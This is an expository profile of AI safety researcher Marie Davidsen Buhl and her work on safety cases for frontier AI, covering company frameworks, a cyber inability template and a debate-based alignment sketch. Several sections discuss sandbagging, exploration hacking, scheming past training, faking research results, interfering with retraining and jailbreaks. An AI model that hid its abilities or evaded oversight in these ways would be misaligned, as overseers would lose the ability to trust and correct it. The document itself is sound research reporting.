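# Marie Davidsen Buhl: from GovAI research to the UK AI Security Institute

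## Education, posts and collaborators

Marie Davidsen Buhl is a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. She works on how developers can show that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, is safe enough to release. Most of what she has published since 2024 is about safety cases, a tool for demonstrating this. Before working on AI safety, she earned a degree in philosophy, politics and economics and had a job looking for new organisations to found.

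*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment. The nuclear and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI companies became interested in them. Typically the developer writes the safety case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides. It has four parts: the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise, so test results alone are not a safety case. A company that has tested whether its model can break into computer networks still has to explain why those tests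 are enough to conclude that releasing the model will not help criminals do serious damage.

Buhl has done this work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). GovAI is a research non-profit that produces analysis for governments and AI companies and trains people for careers in AI policy. It had 30 full-time staff at the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit on AI in 2023, according to the official biography of its chief strategy officer, *Nate Burnikell*. Its purpose, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In February 2025 the government renamed it the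 AI Security Institute and strengthened its focus on security, including national security, as techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reports. Buhl published papers both before and after the change, so her co-authors' institute has the old name in 2024 and the new one from 2025.

### Oxford and Rethink Priorities

Buhl holds a BA in philosophy, politics and economics from the University of Oxford. Three of her employers' biographies list the degree, but none gives the year. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* has the fullest account of her student days. While at Oxford, she helped run the local group of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. She also worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to support other groups in their early and middle stages.

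After her degree, she joined Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as a research analyst on its Existential Security Team. The name refers to existential risks, those that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The five-member team looked for organisations that should exist but did not, then found people to start them and helped with seed funding, operations and mentoring. The team has described itself as concentrating on extreme risks from AI, especially through the governance of AI companies and US policy.

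### The 2023 project list

The best record of what Buhl did there is a list of twenty promising projects that Rethink Priorities published in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Buhl wrote most of the post, and her colleague Jam Kraprayoon wrote about half of the project descriptions.

The team started with about 300 ideas, roughly a fifth from its own brainstorming and the rest from people outside the team. Three researchers scored them using a weighted factor model, which counts some criteria more than others, at about two minutes an idea. One or two trusted people in each relevant field then commented on the leading candidates. Next, one researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30 while another checked the reasoning. Finally, a researcher removed the projects too sensitive to publish and picked a tentative top five. The process took about 100 hours.

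The team estimated a 40% chance that they would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of study, or about eight of the twenty. That was roughly the rate in their previous round, in late 2022. They warned that they were not experts in the fields concerned and that a project's value would depend heavily on who ran it. They also explained that the list leaned towards AI because they were working on the assumption that AI makes up a large majority of existential risk. A company writing a safety case similarly has to state what its conclusion rests on and where it could fail. Still, one quickly written team blog post is weak evidence of how any one member thinks.

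Two of the twenty ideas are close to subjects Buhl later worked on. The first, which made the top five, was coordination among AI companies. Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down and check that a model is safe, so the authors imagined someone setting out concrete standards and bringing the companies together to adopt them voluntarily. They noted that self-governance in other industries has sometimes been a step towards regulation, and they named GovAI among the organisations already thinking about what the standards should be. Buhl later studied both regulation and company practice.

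The second idea was better technology for monitoring who trains large models and for evaluating models before and during deployment, including tools that would let outside auditors examine a model with less risk of it spreading. Evaluations of this kind are the central evidence in the safety case template for hacking ability that Buhl helped write in 2024. But the list is a weak guide to her own thinking at the time, because most of the ideas came from other people, the post doesn't show which descriptions are hers, and the term "safety case" doesn't appear in it.

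### GovAI, IAPS and GovAI again

Buhl spent a winter fellowship at GovAI exploring how developers of frontier AI can provide assurance that their systems are safe before releasing them, according to *Marie Buhl*, a staff biography from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. This fellowship is where the topic first appears as her own subject.

The biography doesn't give the year of Buhl's fellowship. She was at Rethink Priorities in 2023 and was publishing from GovAI by October 2024, so the winter of 2024 is by far the most likely date. Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project on AI governance, according to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*. Some of that year's fellows took up entirely new topics and others extended earlier work. Buhl's project could count as either, because she had already written about standards for AI companies but, judging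 by the 2023 list, not about how a company would prove that it had met them.

At IAPS she was a research analyst on the policy and standards team. Her biography there lists the winter fellowship as past and doesn't mention a longer post at GovAI, so her time at IAPS came between the two. If the fellowship was in early 2024, she can have spent only some months at IAPS before returning to GovAI.

She returned to GovAI as a research scholar, a one-year visiting position that GovAI supported 14 people in during 2024. GovAI's biography of her lists her fields as risk management, deployment policies and frontier AI regulation, and her current work as the use of safety cases in AI governance. The post gave her time to write when GovAI and AISI had begun to study safety cases together. Two papers followed that autumn, within weeks of each other.

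### The move to AISI

The affiliations on Buhl's papers are the best evidence for when she joined AISI, and they place the start of her work there between November 2024 and May 2025. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) lists GovAI as the institution of all five authors. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024) still lists only GovAI for Buhl, but lists AISI for four of her six co-authors. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025) lists both institutions for her and gives her an e-mail address at the government department.

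Buhl's job at AISI may have begun before the end of March 2025. An online index of computer-science authors lists two papers from that month under *Marie Davidsen Buhl*. One is *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of AI safety cases, attributes to AISI. But Buhl had already written one paper with AISI staff while employed elsewhere, and she could have written this one the same way.

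The double affiliation of May 2025 has at least two possible explanations: she may have joined AISI before her year as a research scholar ended, or GovAI may have seconded her. GovAI's report for 2024 mentions unnamed staff on secondment to the department and to AISI. A secondment would fit the addresses well, but no record confirms one.

Her team at AISI is better documented. On 8 May 2025 an edited version of the debate paper was posted from her account on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The post, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), presents the paper as the work of AISI's alignment team. A year later, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) listed AISI as her only affiliation.

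### Collaborators

At GovAI, Buhl's most frequent co-author was Jonas Schuett, who worked on both of the autumn 2024 papers. Schuett is a lawyer who advised the UK Cabinet Office on AI before joining GovAI, according to an OECD profile, *Jonas Schuett*. He now uses the surname Freund. GovAI's profile, *Jonas Freund*, lists Schuett's law degrees, his post of senior research fellow and the two papers with Buhl. He leads GovAI's Risk Management Team and advises AI companies and governments.

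Markus Anderljung co-wrote only the first of those papers, the general one on safety cases. He was then GovAI's director of policy and research, and is now its principal researcher. According to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*, he too had been seconded to the Cabinet Office, where he advised on the UK's approach to regulating AI. He was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Buhl thus learned about safety cases among people who were advising the officials who might one day have to read them.

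Her collaborators at AISI are technical researchers. Geoffrey Irving co-authored most of the work, namely the hacking template, the debate sketch and the 2026 paper. He had led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and was first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge to expose errors. In February 2024, AISI's chair, Hogarth (2024), announced him as a research director in *Third progress report*. Irving started that April and later became chief scientist.

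In his essay *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that AISI set up a Safety Case Team shortly after he arrived and later split it into several teams because different risks called for different work. When developers agree on a threat and have defences in place, as with safeguards against help with biological weapons, AISI's researchers can try to break those defences. Loss of control over an AI system is harder to study because people disagree about whether the threat is plausible, and alignment, he writes, is "subtler still". At first, about 80% of his advisory work was narrow technical advice on safety cases. By the end of his time there, narrow work made up about 20% and dealt with alignment. Buhl's papers with him also moved towards alignment, from a template about what a model is unable to do to arguments about whether a very capable model can be trusted.

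Benjamin Hilton, also at AISI, worked with her on the hacking template and the debate sketch. Jacob Pfau worked with her on the debate sketch, when he was at both AISI and New York University, and on the 2026 paper. Aleksandr Bowkis, another AISI researcher, is that paper's first author.

### Present post

The AI Security Institute's undated web page *Marie Buhl* gives her title as research scientist. She has left GovAI. Its current staff list, *Team*, includes Anderljung and Freund but doesn't list her among the staff or affiliates.

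Several of her closest colleagues have since left AISI. In 2026 Irving decided to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a new organisation, while continuing to advise the institute. In June he and others launched Sequent, a non-profit they soon renamed Resolution. Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution aims to find principled reasons, from both theory and experiment, to be confident that it would be safe. The founding post lists seven people: Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from AISI, and four from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematical learning theory to alignment. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, the host introduced Irving as Resolution's cofounder and chief scientist.

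Buhl is not one of the seven founders. They wrote that more researchers from AISI's alignment team, which was her team in 2025, would be joining them, and they planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. A later announcement by Resolution reports a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs, but it names no new staff. The founders also cite the May 2026 paper that Buhl wrote with Bowkis, Pfau and Irving as an account of what could go wrong with their own plan to automate research. The citation shows a shared interest but is not evidence that she has changed jobs. That paper, which gives an AISI address, is still the latest dated record of her post.

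## Studies of regulation and company practice

Two of Buhl's papers are based on documents rather than experiments or theory. The first, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024), draws on the safety rules of other industries. Buhl wrote it with her GovAI colleagues Gaurav Sett, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung.

They started from a weakness in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies say which risks they test for and what they will do at given levels of capability. A framework covers all of a company's frontier systems, and following it doesn't prove that any one of them is safe. If the company set its danger thresholds too high, it could follow its framework and still release a dangerous system. A safety case covers a single system, and it has to justify the thresholds as well as show that the system stays below them.

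### What other industries do

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally checked that companies followed set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of a whole system. Safety cases spread as the alternative. Companies in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must now get a regulator to approve their safety case before they can be licensed to build or operate a facility. The UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys.

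Buhl and colleagues took their definition from the Ministry's standard. They adapted European rail regulation's three ways of arguing that a risk is acceptable: estimate it directly, compare the system with another one, or show that the system follows accepted guidelines. They also describe a common practice of dividing risks into three bands. Companies must not allow risks in the top band, can leave those in the bottom band alone, and must do everything reasonably practicable to reduce those in between.

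There is little evidence that safety cases work. The paper acknowledges that few empirical studies exist and that critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, though it reports that most practitioners consider them effective. Its main lesson from other industries is that a safety case is only as good as its reviewer. One source for this is the official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

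### One deployment decision

The paper sketches a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. An AI assistant monitors for misuse and alerts a staff member. The company's safety case team first states the objective: the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people must be below one in ten million per year.

The team then makes an inability argument, that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. They break this into capability "red lines" and show that the model crosses none of them. Their evidence includes the expert opinions behind the red lines, test results with the code needed to rerun them, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much the model could improve after release as people find better ways of prompting it and build software that extends it. The sketch allows for a year of such improvements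 and some further training. Beyond that, the company has to write a new case.

A separate review team or an outside auditor checks whether the objective would follow if all the claims were true, and whether the evidence supports each claim. For example, if one red line is helping a novice make a biological weapon, the reviewer might rerun some of the tests and accept the results, but notice that the case omits another way the model could help someone kill 1,000 people. The argument then fails, even though every test was sound. Because the system is assumed to be unsafe at the start, the reviewer rejects the case, and the company has to do more testing, add safeguards or release the model to fewer people. If the reviewer is satisfied, the case goes to senior management for the decision. Under regulation, one government body could both review the case and make the decision.

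After release, the company has to track how many harmful requests the model refuses if the case relies on it refusing a certain share. The company also updates the case when, for example, someone discovers a new jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards.

The one-in-ten-million figure is the least convincing part of the sketch, since the probability is too small to measure with any of the evidence listed. The authors say they don't claim such a case would be sufficient or sound. They expected early safety cases to use a vaguer objective, such as "no unacceptable risk", or a stand-in, such as a capability threshold. They expected later ones to move towards measuring risk directly as methods improved.

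### Self-regulation, regulation and feasibility

Companies could adopt this process without a law requiring it. Buhl and colleagues thought that writing the argument down would expose gaps in it and show what has to change if, for example, a safeguard stops working. Companies would have to produce extra documentation, and those with poor risk management would also have to spend money improving it.

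Governments could start by requiring companies to submit safety cases, without taking any power to block a release. Officials would practise reviewing the cases before they had to enforce anything. Later, a regulator could use them to decide whether a company had complied with the law. Governments could instead write specific rules, which are public, easier for outsiders to check and more predictable for companies. Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, and regulators need discretion to judge them, which leaves room for favours to industry.

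The authors still preferred safety cases for deciding whether the riskiest systems are fit to release. Their reasons were that nobody knew which precise rules would make such systems safe, that companies had more expertise than regulators, and that only a handful of well-funded companies would have to pay for the work, though the authors were unsure whether the number would stay that small. As the frontier advanced, regulators could use what they had learned to write fixed rules for systems at earlier levels of capability.

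They thought companies could produce rudimentary safety cases straight away. Existing frameworks and the reports published with new models already contained inability arguments, so a company could begin by spelling those out. But these arguments fail once a model is capable enough to do the harm. The company must then argue that safeguards would stop the model (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). In 2024 no well-established method could support any of these arguments. Jailbreaks easily defeated safeguards, and a model might behave well in a test because it was being tested. They therefore thought safety cases for future systems would probably need research breakthroughs.

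Buhl and her co-authors argue that a company shouldn't deploy a dangerous system if it can't make an adequate safety case for it. This is their answer to critics who could object that governments shouldn't demand a document nobody knows how to write.

### Comparing company frameworks

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four had done so when the safety case paper came out. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) submitted *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* on 5 February, days before the summit. The paper brought together what companies, governments and researchers thought a good framework should contain, and grouped these practices into risk identification and assessment, risk reduction, and governance. Buhl and her co-authors called the practices "emerging" because frameworks were new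 and changing quickly, and offered the paper as a starting point for discussion.

More companies then published frameworks. At least 12 had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Most of them cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists differences in how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and what they promise to do in the worst case. For example, some would pause development, while others would delete the model.

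All this evidence concerns what companies have promised to do. A published policy can show that a company intends to test its models before release, but not whether the tests were any good or whether an executive overruled the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Schuett has argued that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially because pausing development costs so much. He proposed internal audit teams to check that companies do what they said they would.

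### The objection from safety assurance

A March 2026 paper from the University of York criticises the AI field for borrowing the idea of a safety case without much of the practice behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan explain that in established industries a company begins the safety case when it starts developing a system and maintains it until the system is retired. They argue that safety cases for AI mostly address whether a finished model is safe to release. They compare this with aerospace, where safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development rather than from a test without a crash. Drawing on the Nimrod review, which Buhl and her co-authors also cite, they warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

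They add that if the methods don't carry over, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI.

The 2024 paper partly addresses this. Buhl and colleagues call the safety case a living document and recommend sketching it while planning a training run, using the sketch to choose safeguards during training, and updating it after release. The York authors acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses these steps. The discussion consists of one box and one recommendation, with no worked example of how a decision early in training would support the final argument.

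In the York paper's short example, a model can help with weapons partly because its training data contains relevant information, and there is too much data to remove all of that information. The company therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse such requests. Since this doesn't always work, it adds a second kind of safety training. Someone with formal responsibility then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The document records each decision and the reason for it.

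Such a record is most useful when engineers know how each decision affects the finished product. AI developers often don't know this, and the York researchers themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be difficult to apply to frontier AI. Tests of the finished model will therefore probably have to count for more in AI than in aerospace, even if a company starts its record early.

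Two of the paper's narrower criticisms are aimed at other researchers but also apply to Buhl and her co-authors. The first is that turning safety cases into fixed standards defeats the purpose of a flexible method. The 2024 paper has a good defence, because it proposed fixed rules mainly for risks that regulators understand better and for capabilities that are no longer at the frontier. The second criticism concerns reviewing a safety case alongside a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. The 2024 paper suggests this to reduce confirmation bias. The York authors say the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, but don't give its reasons.

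They also criticise *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Benjamin Hilton, Buhl and others, for implying that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems. They think safety culture may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

### Risk reports instead

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposes that instead of safety cases, companies publish reports containing all the significant evidence about catastrophic risk at the company, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that the company can't rule out. The company wouldn't have to state how high the risk is.

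Greenblatt worries that people writing a safety case come under pressure to make the model look safe. Their task is to argue that it is safe, and they probably know that the company won't stop if they fail. In a risk report, they would give the strongest arguments on both sides.

Greenblatt also gives the best argument against his own proposal, which is that the burden of proof should be on the company. Evidence will be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for it. Saying that a company can't show safety then suggests that it should stop, whereas saying that there is no compelling evidence of danger suggests that it may continue. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, but he expects companies to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would make anyone act. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

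The disagreement is mostly about what happens after a bad safety case. Greenblatt's objection is strong where nobody outside the company can stop a release. It is weaker where a regulator can respond to a bad case by refusing approval, as in nuclear power. The York reply is that a proper safety case also gathers evidence about risk throughout development, but Greenblatt doubts that companies would write proper ones.

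### Law and practice in late 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require safety cases. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they release them, and notify the state of serious incidents. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

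The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. The code comes closest to what Buhl and her co-authors proposed. Companies that sign it must write a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. They don't have to call the report a safety case, but it must include two of the main parts of one, an argument and a scope.

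Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports that look a lot like safety cases. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases part of its argument on numbered claims about misalignment. The claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds. These roughly match the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments in the 2024 paper.

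METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The 2024 paper considered such arguments from inability feasible, but expected them to fail as models improved.

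The review was fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. Even so, examples found only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR has also criticised Anthropic's reasoning about AI that automates research and development. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. In its November review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviews show that an outside reviewer can find serious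 faults, but METR has no power to stop a release, whereas a regulator reviewing rail or nuclear power would.

METR's experience also supports Greenblatt's view on when to assess risk. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes regular company-wide assessments as much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release. A safety case tied to public release could miss harm a model does while only company staff are using it. The 2024 paper allows for safety cases about internal use, but its main example is a public release.

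In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

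## Worked-out safety arguments

Buhl has co-written two detailed attempts at a safety case. The first, from November 2024, is an argument that a model isn't capable enough to help hackers do serious damage. The second, from May 2025, is an argument that a company can trust a very capable model to do research. Neither describes a real system. Buhl and her co-authors wanted to find out how such an argument would work and where it would fail.

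### The hacking template

Goemans and colleagues wrote the 2024 template for developers to fill in with their own test results. They chose hacking because researchers understood its risks fairly well, and an inability argument because it was the simplest kind. They started with a broad claim and broke it into narrower ones until each was specific enough to support with evidence. They also noted "defeaters", or reasons a step might fail.

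The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The authors don't put a number on "unacceptable", because nobody could measure such a risk reliably and a number would make the argument look more rigorous than it was. This is more honest than the numerical limit in Buhl's paper from a few weeks earlier, but it gives a reviewer less to check.

Next, the authors separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This could fail if the harm comes too fast, or if the developer doesn't want to lose money by shutting down its product. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't take it back.

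For familiar attacks, the developer lists scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the model on the easiest scenarios, assuming that if it can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. One defeater is that the developer's list may be incomplete, because governments keep some attack methods secret. The assumption is also doubtful, because AI models are often good at some hard tasks and bad at some easy ones.

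Since nobody can test a model on a real power grid, the developer uses capture-the-flag exercises, where participants break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. It sets the pass mark by measuring how well people at different skill levels do. The claim holds if a non-expert using the model still does worse than a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. But evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises the model is bad at, and volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motives.

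Finally, the developer has to show that a low score means low ability. Better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and extra training can all raise a model's score greatly. Other people may discover improvements and keep them secret, and a hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators. The authors suggest setting a cautious pass mark to allow for this. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 the authors thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to do this. They expected extra training to bring out most hidden abilities, though it might not if the training examples were poor.

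This argument no longer works for the strongest models, which by late 2026 could find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in real software, well beyond the apprentice level. Developers of these models must instead argue that safeguards, monitoring or restricted access keep the risk acceptable. An inability argument can still work for weaker models. Developers could also raise the pass mark, but they would then be claiming something different, such as that the model doesn't help expert hackers. The template also covers only attackers becoming more skilled. It leaves more frequent attacks and attacks by AI systems acting on their own to later research, and both matter more now.

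Much of the template is still useful, because a company relying on safeguards also needs to know which attackers it is guarding against and what the model could do for them.

### How sure the argument can make anyone

The template treats each claim as either true or false, although the paper acknowledges that a developer would be more confident in some claims than others. Small doubts about individual claims can add up to a larger doubt about the conclusion. For example, if a conclusion needs three independent claims to be true, and a developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

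In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through one small part of the hacking template, the promise to deal with new kinds of attack. They gave the company one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. The argument has seven components, including the assumptions that link these steps. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the company would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component. The full safety case would have many more components, and 95% may not be enough when the possible harm is severe.

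The calculation is somewhat unfair to careful authors, because writing out a hidden assumption improves an argument but also adds a component, which lowers the total. The method assumes that the components are independent and that the conclusion needs all of them. A developer can make a stronger case with several lines of evidence for the same claim, provided they don't share a weakness. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it shows how hard it would be to justify a high one.

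The individual probabilities are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all instances of the small language model GPT-4o-mini. The panel gave each defeater in the template a 62% to 73% chance of holding, except for a model scheming its way past extra training, which it gave 19%. The answers barely changed when the researchers ran the panel again, but that shows only that the model is consistent. The panel had done well on 100 general forecasting questions with known answers, but nobody knows the right answers for the defeaters.

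Buhl and her colleagues at AISI acknowledged these problems. In March 2025, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety Cases* that safety cases could help decision-makers, and set out open questions about how to write them. In a post about the paper, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues said that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. Among other things, they didn't know how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence, or how far test results apply outside the test. They hoped to solve many of these problems by writing more templates and sketches.

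### Debate as a training method

The 2025 sketch covers models too capable for an inability argument. Developers usually train a model by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when people can't tell whether an answer is good, which researchers call the scalable oversight problem.

One proposed solution is debate, in which a human judge decides which of two AI systems is right and the winner gets the reward. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large piece of software. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step that uses a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without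 understanding the rest of the code.

The debaters follow one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. The hope is that good debaters, like good Go players, choose the line that matters, so that a single debate is evidence of who would have won if they had explored every line.

Dishonest debaters can exploit this. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains one. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has turned up in experiments as well as in theory.

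Buhl and her co-authors based their sketch on prover-estimator debate, a version designed to prevent this. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and labels its probability too high or too low. If one claim in ten is false and neither system can identify which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true. The prover can then do little better than chance, so it gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

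But an honest prover can also lose if its argument is unstable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about the whole. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug found that it works. If two-thirds did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 did, one wrong study is enough, so ρ is 50. Rejecting correct but unstable arguments makes the method less useful but not less safe.

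### The debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues imagine a company using a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send in a question, and the agent spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take humans one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the model helps staff plan research but can't run code. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

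The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it in the same way while it works. It also trains a checker to debate each finished paper several times, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
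3. The error rate stays low once the agent is at work.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The biggest gap is in the first claim. A model might avoid trying certain good arguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Its rewards would level off and it would look fully trained. The paper leaves open how to rule this out. One of its suggestions is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward holds up, it probably wasn't holding back. Even without exploration hacking, ordinary training might get stuck before it finds the best strategies.

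For the second claim, the company doesn't know the right answers to check the agent's against, so it compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every line of argument to the end and asks a judge about each one. It then has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers and argue that the imaginary procedure would usually be right. Either could be false. A good researcher's hunch may be hard to defend step by step, and a dishonest debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. People also make systematic mistakes, which more training doesn't average out. The judges in the sketch are AI models that imitate people, so those models have to be accurate and honest too. The authors expected that getting good human input would be among the hardest parts.

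Continued training supports the third claim, because an agent that behaved well in training only to avoid being changed would still face the same debates after deployment. This works only if the company retrains the agent often enough and makes sure the agent can't interfere with the retraining.

For the fourth claim, the sketch assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. It then compares the number of errors the agent is likely to make before the reset with the number needed for sabotage. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten errors, so the research is safe if sabotage takes hundreds of errors but not if it takes five. Nobody knows how many errors sabotage would take, and the number may fall as the agent improves. The agent might also leave out a promising idea or mislead people with true statements, which a debate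 about accuracy could miss. The sketch doesn't work through the dangers of malicious code or of the agent escaping.

The argument applies only where a few mistakes can't do much damage. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, the last two claims fail. Buhl and her co-authors conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It is a research plan in the form of a safety case and does not certify any system. Still, it was the first detailed sketch to use theory about training as its main evidence.

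### Turning gaps into research problems

UK AISI's alignment team built its research agenda around such gaps. In a May 2025 post, AISI described a plan to sketch safety cases, find the gaps, and fund specialists to work on them, including people who had never studied alignment. Pfau (2025) explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that researchers could then make many attempts at each problem in parallel. He hoped most of the problems would still matter if someone replaced debate with another training method.

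The team split the problem of exploration hacking, for example, into several smaller tasks. Experimenters could train models to do it and test ways of catching them. Other researchers could look for situations where an apparently well-behaved model would act badly. Theorists could study whether a model that seems to have stopped improving really has. To deal with human error, the team proposed assuming that judges are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, and designing a debate that reports uncertainty when those mistakes could change the answer.

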